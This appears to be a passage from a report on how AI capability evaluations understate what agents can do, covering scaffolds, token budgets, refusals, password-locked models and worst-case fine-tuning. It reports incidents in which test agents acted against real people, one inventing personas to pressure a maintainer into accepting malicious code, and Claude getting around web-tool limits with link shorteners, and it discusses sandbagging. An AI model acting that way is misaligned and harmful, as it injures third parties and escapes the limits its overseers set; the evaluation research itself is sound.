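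METR then tried to raise the success rate by adding tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and by having the model propose eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR also tried two popular open-source agents with the same model: AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold. The ReAct agent had done very poorly before METR gave it a way to handle long command outputs. Evidently, a well-known scaffold can still fail to bring out what a model can do.

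METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it well. But METR may have mismeasured both steps. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure is probably too low. The second step may understate what others could achieve, because METR could not work on the model's weights directly. The tasks were also not especially dangerous. OpenAI may have put less work into training its models to attack computers than to answer questions, which would leave more room for improvement on attacks.

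In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI's offensive abilities, found a large gain on hacking tasks. They used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises for secondary-school students. The benchmark's creators had reported that GPT-4 solved 40%, Google DeepMind had reported 29% for its Gemini 1.0, and a team with a more elaborate scaffold had reached 72%. Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%.

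The original scaffold allowed ten turns, showed the model only its last five actions and cut each output to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Palisade kept the full history, raised the output limit to 3,500 characters, installed the hacking tools that the model kept trying to use, and had the model reason before each action and make a plan partway through. Removing any one of these improvements from the finished agent made little difference. It still solved 78 tasks without the extra software, and the same number without the plan. Going back to the old way of reading the model's commands caused the largest loss of any scaffold change, eight tasks.

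The jump from 29% to 95% exaggerates the effect of elicitation, because the two results came from different models and Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. Even if all 15 counted as failures, the agent would have solved 81 out of 100. In the fairest comparison, which keeps the model fixed, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in the old scaffold with ten attempts at each, and 79 in the new one with five. Some contamination is likely, since an agent told to guess flags without doing the work got nine right, although seven of those tasks may have been easy.

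Differences in the starting scaffolds probably explain much of the difference between the METR and Palisade results. METR's simple scaffold already worked fairly well, while the one Palisade replaced discarded most of the information the model needed to see.

### Scaffolds in 2025 and 2026

Palisade's engineers improved their agent by reading its logs. By 2025 a model could do some of this work itself. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing under $36, and no outside help. The attacker used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly available model that solved 58% of a 36-task InterCode test set on a single attempt.

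Researchers tried five ways of improving a model's success rate: more attempts, more turns per attempt, having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, fine-tuning it on its own successes, and having it redesign its own scaffold. Rewriting the prompt worked best within the budget, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point, to above 80%. Fine-tuning also helped, although the model had only 33 successful runs to learn from.

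Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because successes are easy to recognise. Wei and colleagues looked at seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and none had included prompt rewriting, fine-tuning on successes or scaffold redesign. However, their figure compares a single attempt with several, and an attacker can't always make several. A login page, for example, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, which in the study took more computing power and gained less within the $36 budget.

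*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that scaffolds still made a large difference to newer models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a version that writes a plan before acting, and a version that splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

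The gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points, but a software fault (a spurious failure, in METR's terms) had crashed many of its runs in the two planning scaffolds. When Starace excluded those runs, the gap widened to 28 points.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data did not support this. Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from planning on the harder questions. Some of that gain may come from tools, because the ReAct loop had a web browser while the others had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also kept the models' built-in reasoning off to save money, and a model that plans well on its own might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

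METR found almost no difference in time horizon when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents on which Anthropic and OpenAI have spent far more effort. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which it succeeds at a stated rate. METR re-sampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5. Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5% of the samples with GPT-5.

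One likely reason is that Codex and Claude Code are both meant for working alongside a person. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

Hacking tests give mixed evidence on whether specialised scaffolds outperform general ones. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark built around real software vulnerabilities, reports similar success rates with GPT-4.1 for two general coding agents and two agents designed for capture-the-flag exercises. But in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a specialised scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which one model directs several others, clearly beat the existing scaffolds. A penetration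 test is an authorised attack on an organisation's systems to find its weak points. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS outperformed Codex running the same model. The older scaffolds mostly reported flaws that an automatic scanner would find, and two of them also ran into refusals that ARTEMIS avoided with the same models.

The length of the work may explain the difference. The other scaffolds could not keep going for ten hours or more, and a simple loop that does well on a self-contained exercise may lose track of what it is doing in a large network. If so, short exercises will understate how useful specialised scaffolds would be to a patient attacker.

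The best scaffold can differ from one model to another, so testers can't find it once and reuse it for every model. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of agents and found that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

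This is a smaller problem for ranking models than for judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which depends on its absolute score. Starace cites work by Ndzomga (2026) with 33 scaffolds, in which the ranking of models stayed stable even when their absolute scores became hard to predict.

### When safer testing lowers the score

An attacker's agent can use the internet to download tools, read manuals and look up recent vulnerabilities, so testers who want to match the attacker have a reason to give their agent the same access. AISI gave its agent internet access, and this went wrong in July 2026.

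AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The testers switched off the developers' misuse filters and opened internet access so that agents could download what they needed. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. A faulty prompt contributed by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules.

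AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on October 1, 2026, reports that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring runs as they happen and resumed most of its testing. Testers now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default in these exercises.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

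These precautions seem justified, but they can widen the elicitation gap because criminals won't adopt them. METR's list of spurious failures includes a sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which an agent runs) that is stricter than the testers intended. A deliberately strict sandbox can lower the score in the same way, but the testers can't simply loosen it.

How much missing tools lower an agent's score depends on the task. Palisade's agent solved only three fewer tasks without the extra software, but 12 of the original 100 tasks required internet resources that it could not reach. If Palisade had kept those tasks, a perfect agent would have scored only 88%.

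Testers can recover some of the loss by installing likely tools in advance, keeping offline copies of manuals and software libraries, or allowing connections to approved sites only. They can estimate the remaining loss by running harmless tasks with and without the restrictions, and add the difference to the safety margin. The estimate will be imperfect, partly because an agent with open internet access may find a published solution to the exercise, in which case the difference overstates the lost ability.

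## Fixed budgets of tokens, turns and attempts

An agent with a clear prompt and the right tools can still fail because the test ended too early. Testers limit the tokens, turns, time or money a run may use and the number of attempts at each task. These limits keep tests affordable. For a long time they seemed harmless, because most models soon got stuck and a larger budget would only have cost more.

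A cap on total tokens allows an agent fewer steps than it might seem to, because the agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 100 steps use about five million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated how many tokens a task needs by finding the fewest any agent used in a successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag exercises. It found that this number rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. More exactly, it rose in proportion to that time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0.

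Suppose an hour-long task needs a million tokens. An eight-hour task then needs 8 million if token use grows in proportion to task length, and 4.3 million if it grows as task length to the power 0.7. With a cap of 2.5 million, the agent can finish the first task but not the second. The testers learn only that the second task needs more than 2.5 million tokens, which statisticians call a censored result, but they score it as an ordinary failure.

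A token cap understated what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do on the six hacking tasks in AISI's collection that take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the cap. The number of tokens a long task takes can evidently differ a good deal between models, so testers can't work out the right budget from human time alone.

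### The budget curve

Instead of reporting one score at one cap, testers can draw a budget curve, which shows the success rate at every budget up to the cap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give an exact definition. Let s_i be the final score of run i, which is 1 if the agent submitted a correct answer at any point and 0 if it never did. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The curve for a single run is

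S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The budget curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × [S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)]

Suppose an agent makes four runs at a task. It succeeds after one million tokens in one run, after six million in another, and never in the other two. Its success rate is zero for budgets below one million tokens, 25% from one million up to six million, and 50% from six million on.

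To judge whether a curve is still rising where the test stopped, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The quantity g is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) to convert it into a gain per tenfold increase. If an agent scores 58% at five million tokens and 60% at ten million, g is 2/0.301, or 6.6 percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues describe the remaining growth as weak if g is below one percentage point.

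The one-point threshold is very low. The hacking data include 71 exercises with five runs each, or 355 runs per model. One run that succeeds in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.9 points, and two give 1.9. A model can therefore count as still improving because of two late successes, which may be luck.

An agent's score two million tokens into a long run may also differ from its score when it is limited to two million tokens. METR points out that an agent that knows its budget might choose a different strategy, as a person would with a day for a job instead of a week. If so, the low-budget end of a curve from long runs understates what the agent could do if it knew it had to finish quickly. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is.

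### Uneven gains on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside hacking, and added AISI's earlier results for ten models on the 71 hacking exercises and for five models on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. Each model had five runs at each task, except on the five main benchmarks, where it had five runs with feedback on whether its answer was correct and five without.

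All six models on the main benchmarks used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The caps on the two hacking benchmarks were 50 and 100 million. When an agent's history grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary (compaction). In the main tests an agent could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run if the agent kept submitting the same answer.

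The table gives the average gain when the budget rose from the level that published tests typically use. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
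| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little because its typical budget was already close to the expanded one. All six models were still improving at the cap, and their gain per tenfold increase in budget was nearly as large as on FrontierMath. HealthBench's budget, by contrast, grew more than 600-fold, but every model had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

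The two largest gains are uncertain. Across models, the gain was 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

AISI thinks more tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. This fits the results on HealthBench, where the agent has no tools and cannot test its advice, and on the hacking exercises, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

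A model's performance can level off before the cap for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of it.

McFadyen and colleagues also asked where the gains between model generations came from. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks where this could be tested. They solved those tasks more reliably on five of the six, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. If newer models' gains come mainly from hard tasks that take many tokens, a low fixed cap hides more of their ability than of an older model's. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending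 on the collection.

### Credit for any correct answer

A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. This raised scores by between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam) compared with counting only the first answer. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or the last answer when the agent got no feedback. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. Success rates stayed the same on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

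In one of the two conditions, the program gave the agent feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where further answers added 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether the agent eventually succeeded.

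Whether a hazard test should include such feedback depends on what the attacker would know. Feedback is realistic for exploits, because attackers can test them themselves, but a score that relies on it would overstate the danger from toxin recipes.

Allowing many answers also gives a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues checked this on Humanity's Last Exam, which a language model grades, and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, grading errors would inflate the result of ten attempts by at most about half a percentage point.

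### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published tests with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 or later gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

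The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, needed even more tokens. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million. In AISI's later tests, which allowed up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. A tester who stopped at ten million tokens would have concluded that neither model could complete it.

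On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

S(b) = 5% + 25% × log(b/2) / log(25), with b in millions of tokens

Suppose the developer's threshold is 20%. The model has to gain 15 of the 25 points, or three-fifths of the distance on the logarithmic scale, so it reaches the threshold at about 14 million tokens (2 × 25^0.6). At 10 million tokens it scores 17.5%, so testers who stopped there would place it just below the threshold. Testers who stopped at 2 million would see a score of 5% and probably think it was far below.

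The same rule implies that the model would reach about 35% at 100 million tokens, but extrapolating that far is risky. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank, so a straight line through the steep part would overestimate performance at larger budgets.

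Some models stop improving much earlier. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that government institutes jointly ran on two unnamed models, using InterCode-CTF and Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges. Both models reached diminishing returns before one million tokens. One used up its 2.5 million tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the cap barely changed its success rate. The transcripts show it restating nearly the same plan in 55% of its runs, which may explain why.

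*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents assigned to improve another model by training it further. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. That alone doesn't show that the agent was stuck, because the second half of any budget only doubles the tokens spent. On harder tasks, however, the agent mostly used extra tokens to refine its initial strategy when it needed a different one.

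### Time horizons depend on the budget

A cap also changes a model's time horizon. METR (2026) calculates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates the success rate to the length of the task. The curve has two parameters, the length h at which the model succeeds half the time and a number β that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for a success rate p is

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

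For p = 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. For p = 80%, it equals 1/4, so a model with h = 8 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours. If a cap turns successes on long tasks into failures, the fitted curve starts to fall at shorter task lengths and the horizon is shorter.

On AISI's hacking tasks, the best current models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. When AISI described the task collection earlier in 2026, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably partly extrapolated.

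The token cap can't be the only thing limiting these models. The tokens a task needs rise no faster than the human time it takes, so if the cap were the only limit, 20 times the tokens should have made the horizon at least 20 times as long. It became about seven times as long. Agents presumably also lose track of long tasks or make mistakes they don't recover from.

Lyptus Research, a separate group, found a comparable effect with 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

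Newer models make better use of large budgets, so a cap also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder, the horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget, instead of every 67 to 91. A government that relied only on the capped figure would underestimate both what the models can do and how fast they are improving.

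### Repeated attempts and unequal tasks

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10). Applying the same calculation to a benchmark on which the model averages 5% will usually overestimate its success rate over ten attempts.

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving ten of them and no chance of solving the other 90. Its average is still 5%. With ten attempts at each task, it will solve nearly all of the first group and none of the second, so it scores about 10%.

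If a model solves an average of 5% of a benchmark's tasks in a single attempt, ten independent attempts at each task will solve at most about 40% on average. It reaches that maximum only if all the tasks are equally hard for it. If difficulty varies, the average is lower, because some attempts go to tasks the model would have solved anyway and others to tasks it will almost never solve.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how failure rates fall as a model gets more attempts. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. The average of that chance over a benchmark shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, because on a few problems each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. The model solves some of these for the first time long after it has solved the easier ones.

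Testers who want to know how a model does over ten attempts therefore have to measure it task by task. Repeated attempts can change the result considerably. In the joint exercise by Seah and colleagues, one model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 59% on ten long attack scenarios but succeeded at least once on nine of them.

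The success rate that matters depends on the attacker. For someone trying to break into one particular company, it is the model's chance of success against that company's systems, which an average over other tasks may badly misstate. An attacker with no particular target can try many companies and break into the ones that turn out to be easy.

### One long run or many short ones

An attacker with 50 million tokens can use them in one serial run or divide them among parallel attempts. In AISI's example, a single run of 50 million tokens has a 30% chance of success. If all the tasks were equally hard, 25 separate runs of 2 million tokens, each with a 5% chance, would have a 72% chance of at least one success. If instead the model always solved one task in twenty and never solved the others, the 25 short runs would still solve only 5% of the tasks, far fewer than the single 50-million-token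 run.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this on their five main benchmarks by dividing the expanded budget among ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by 6 points on TerminalBench and by only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

The questions in the first two benchmarks stand alone, so starting a new attempt loses little. In the other three, the agent builds up work in a computer environment, and a run that stops too early leaves nothing useful. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs beat a single run only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, compared with about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam.

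Newer models gained less from splitting a token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, the three most recent models in the study did worse with ten runs than with one. Splitting can fail completely on a long attack such as The Last Ones. An attacker with 100 million tokens could make three attempts with more than 30 million each, but ten attempts with 10 million each would all have stopped well before the point where any model completed it.

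*When Agents Slow Down* suggests a way to decide when to stop a run and start a fresh attempt. It measures the quality of solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single further attempt ten times out of eleven, so making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points. Once a tenfold increase in a long run's budget adds less than this, continuing the run no longer has an advantage over starting again.

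All these comparisons assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt among the failures, which is easier with exploits than with medical answers.

### Cost per success

A low success rate can make an affordable attack look unlikely. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. In one of Irregular's challenges, which involves a program that uses a cryptographic method incorrectly, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run. Each success therefore cost about $224, which almost any criminal could afford.

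A second challenge, which required moving through a network, had a higher success rate of 4.2% but was much more expensive, at $965 per success. Each run could last 1,000 turns instead of 100 and cost about $40. The second challenge looks easier for an attacker by success rate but considerably harder by cost.

The cost per success also depends on the token budget. It is high when the budget is very small, because the agent rarely succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found this dip in their own data and suggest that evaluators use it to choose a budget.

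The dip, however, marks the budget with the lowest cost per success, and harder tasks may need a larger one. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on Cybench with a spending cap for each task. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive model, solved 76% of the tasks at $1.03 per success with a cap of $0.80, and 86% at $1.45 per success with a cap of $2.10. Testers who chose the lower cap would have understated the model's success rate by ten percentage points, and an attacker after one of the harder targets would be willing to pay the extra 42 cents per success.

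If a model never succeeds, testers can't calculate its cost per success, but they can still set a lower limit on it. Suppose a model fails 100 times at $1 per run. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would put the average cost of a success at about $34. One hundred failures may therefore be weak evidence that an attacker with a few hundred dollars would fail.

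The measure is most useful for assessing attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is less useful for an intelligence agency with one chance at a well-guarded system, where a failed attempt could alert the defenders. Costs also fall after a test. Irregular suggests a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. A developer that relies on high attack costs to keep people safe must recalculate them as prices change.

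### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget is useful for comparing models. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, although it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often on its hacking tasks that it can't calculate a horizon for them. The cap also allows comparison with earlier models.

Kassianik and colleagues also make the practical argument that a company buying a security agent has a limited budget and wants to know which model does the most with it. Spending more may also help little. On a set of defensive tasks, in which the agent searches logs to investigate an attack, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

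A fixed cap favours whichever model works well at that cap. Kassianik and colleagues compared the Cybench scores of completed runs with the scores the same runs would have had under a cap of $0.80. The higher limit added 18.8 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which solved most of its tasks cheaply. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 36 points to 20. The cap's unit matters too, because two models with the same token cap may cost very different amounts to run.

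METR advises that a single budget is enough if the curve flattens early. Where it keeps rising, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range and publishing the whole curve. AISI already uses two token caps for its hacking exercises, testing recent models with up to 2.5 million tokens on one group of tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones, with about five runs per task.

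To argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, evaluators need to test it with a budget that matches what an attacker could spend, and the small cap is far below that. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an amateur could afford many of them.

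## Refusals, fine-tuning and models that hold back

A larger budget doesn't help if the model refuses the task at the start. A model may refuse because its developer trained it to. It may also have the knowledge a task needs but no training in using it, like the base version of GPT-4 that METR tested, or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Any of these can make a capable model score like one that lacks the ability, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

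### Refusals and helpful-only models

In August 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Human experts score about 20% on one of its biology tests, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because OpenAI had taught it to refuse such questions. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave it further training that rewarded compliance and improved its ability in biology, after which it beat the experts.

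Discarding refusals, as Harding and Sharadin advise, can instead overstate what a model can do. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 24 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 24% if refusals count as failures and 60% if they are discarded, but 60% is too high if the refused questions are the hardest. If a model refuses every question, discarding refusals leaves nothing to score. Testers therefore prefer a helpful-only model, which attempts every question.

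A helpful-only model shows roughly what attackers could get from a model after getting past its refusals. Attackers who can use a model only through the developer's service have to rely on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) or split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. Wallace's team used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 to approximate the most such attackers could achieve.

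Training a model to comply doesn't fix other causes of failure, such as being poor at searching the web or at spotting an error in a laboratory procedure. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that training against open refusals could even hide a problem, by producing a model that agrees to every request and then quietly does the work badly. The training can also make the model less capable. Wallace's team was able to avoid any loss on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but when Taylor's team tried similar training, scores on most tasks fell. Before trusting a low score from a helpful-only model, testers should check that it still does as well as the original on harmless tasks.

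### Abilities locked behind a password

To measure how well fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability, researchers need a model they know has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the model's performance with the password as the standard for full recovery.

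The four main tasks were writing code, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions. For the first three, which require a long answer, training repeatedly on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is so short that a model learns little from it. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others.

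The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the team used solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often remained far below their own level with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

If nobody can write good solutions but a program can check them, testers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the locked model's ability to write code and explain bugs. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model copied a weak model that was so bad at it that there were few correct answers to reward.

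*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a chosen signal to a model's internal state while it runs. It tested them on password-locked models and on a tougher kind made by circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model and steering did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. One explanation, from *What Lies Beyond Perception*, is that a prompt can work only where the model imitates a weaker one imperfectly, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself.

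These locks may be easier to open than natural ones because researchers added them at the end of training, as a simple rule, to a skill they had just strengthened. Greenblatt's team partly addressed this with a toy model that had the lock from the start of training. Opening it took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Wallace's team at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make a real model, gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking exercises with a command line.

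The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it matched o3 on average. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and from the browser. The biology version still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The hacking version's gain on professional capture-the-flag exercises was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss clearly beat o3. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. It failed mostly because of general faults such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to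 solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for an intruder who has to stay unnoticed.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the threshold at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach "High" either. OpenAI released the original model and kept the fine-tuned versions private.

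Wallace's team also argued that gpt-oss added little to what other downloadable models could already do in biology. They had not fine-tuned those models as they had gpt-oss, so the comparison, if anything, overstated how much gpt-oss added. They acknowledge that if each new model is compared only with the last, a long series of small steps could take public models past a dangerous level without any single release looking important.

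The result is less reassuring about hacking, because the scaffolds were basic and the training set contained no real undiscovered flaws. Wei and colleagues did improve a smaller model by fine-tuning it on its own successful hacks, though their model started with less training as an agent. OpenAI's experiment gives a better idea of what a well-funded attacker could have done with gpt-oss in 2025 than of what fine-tuning can do in general.

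### When the weights are public

AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, because anyone can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. An ordinary skilled attacker can then fine-tune the model, so a test without fine-tuning does not measure the capability accessible to that attacker.

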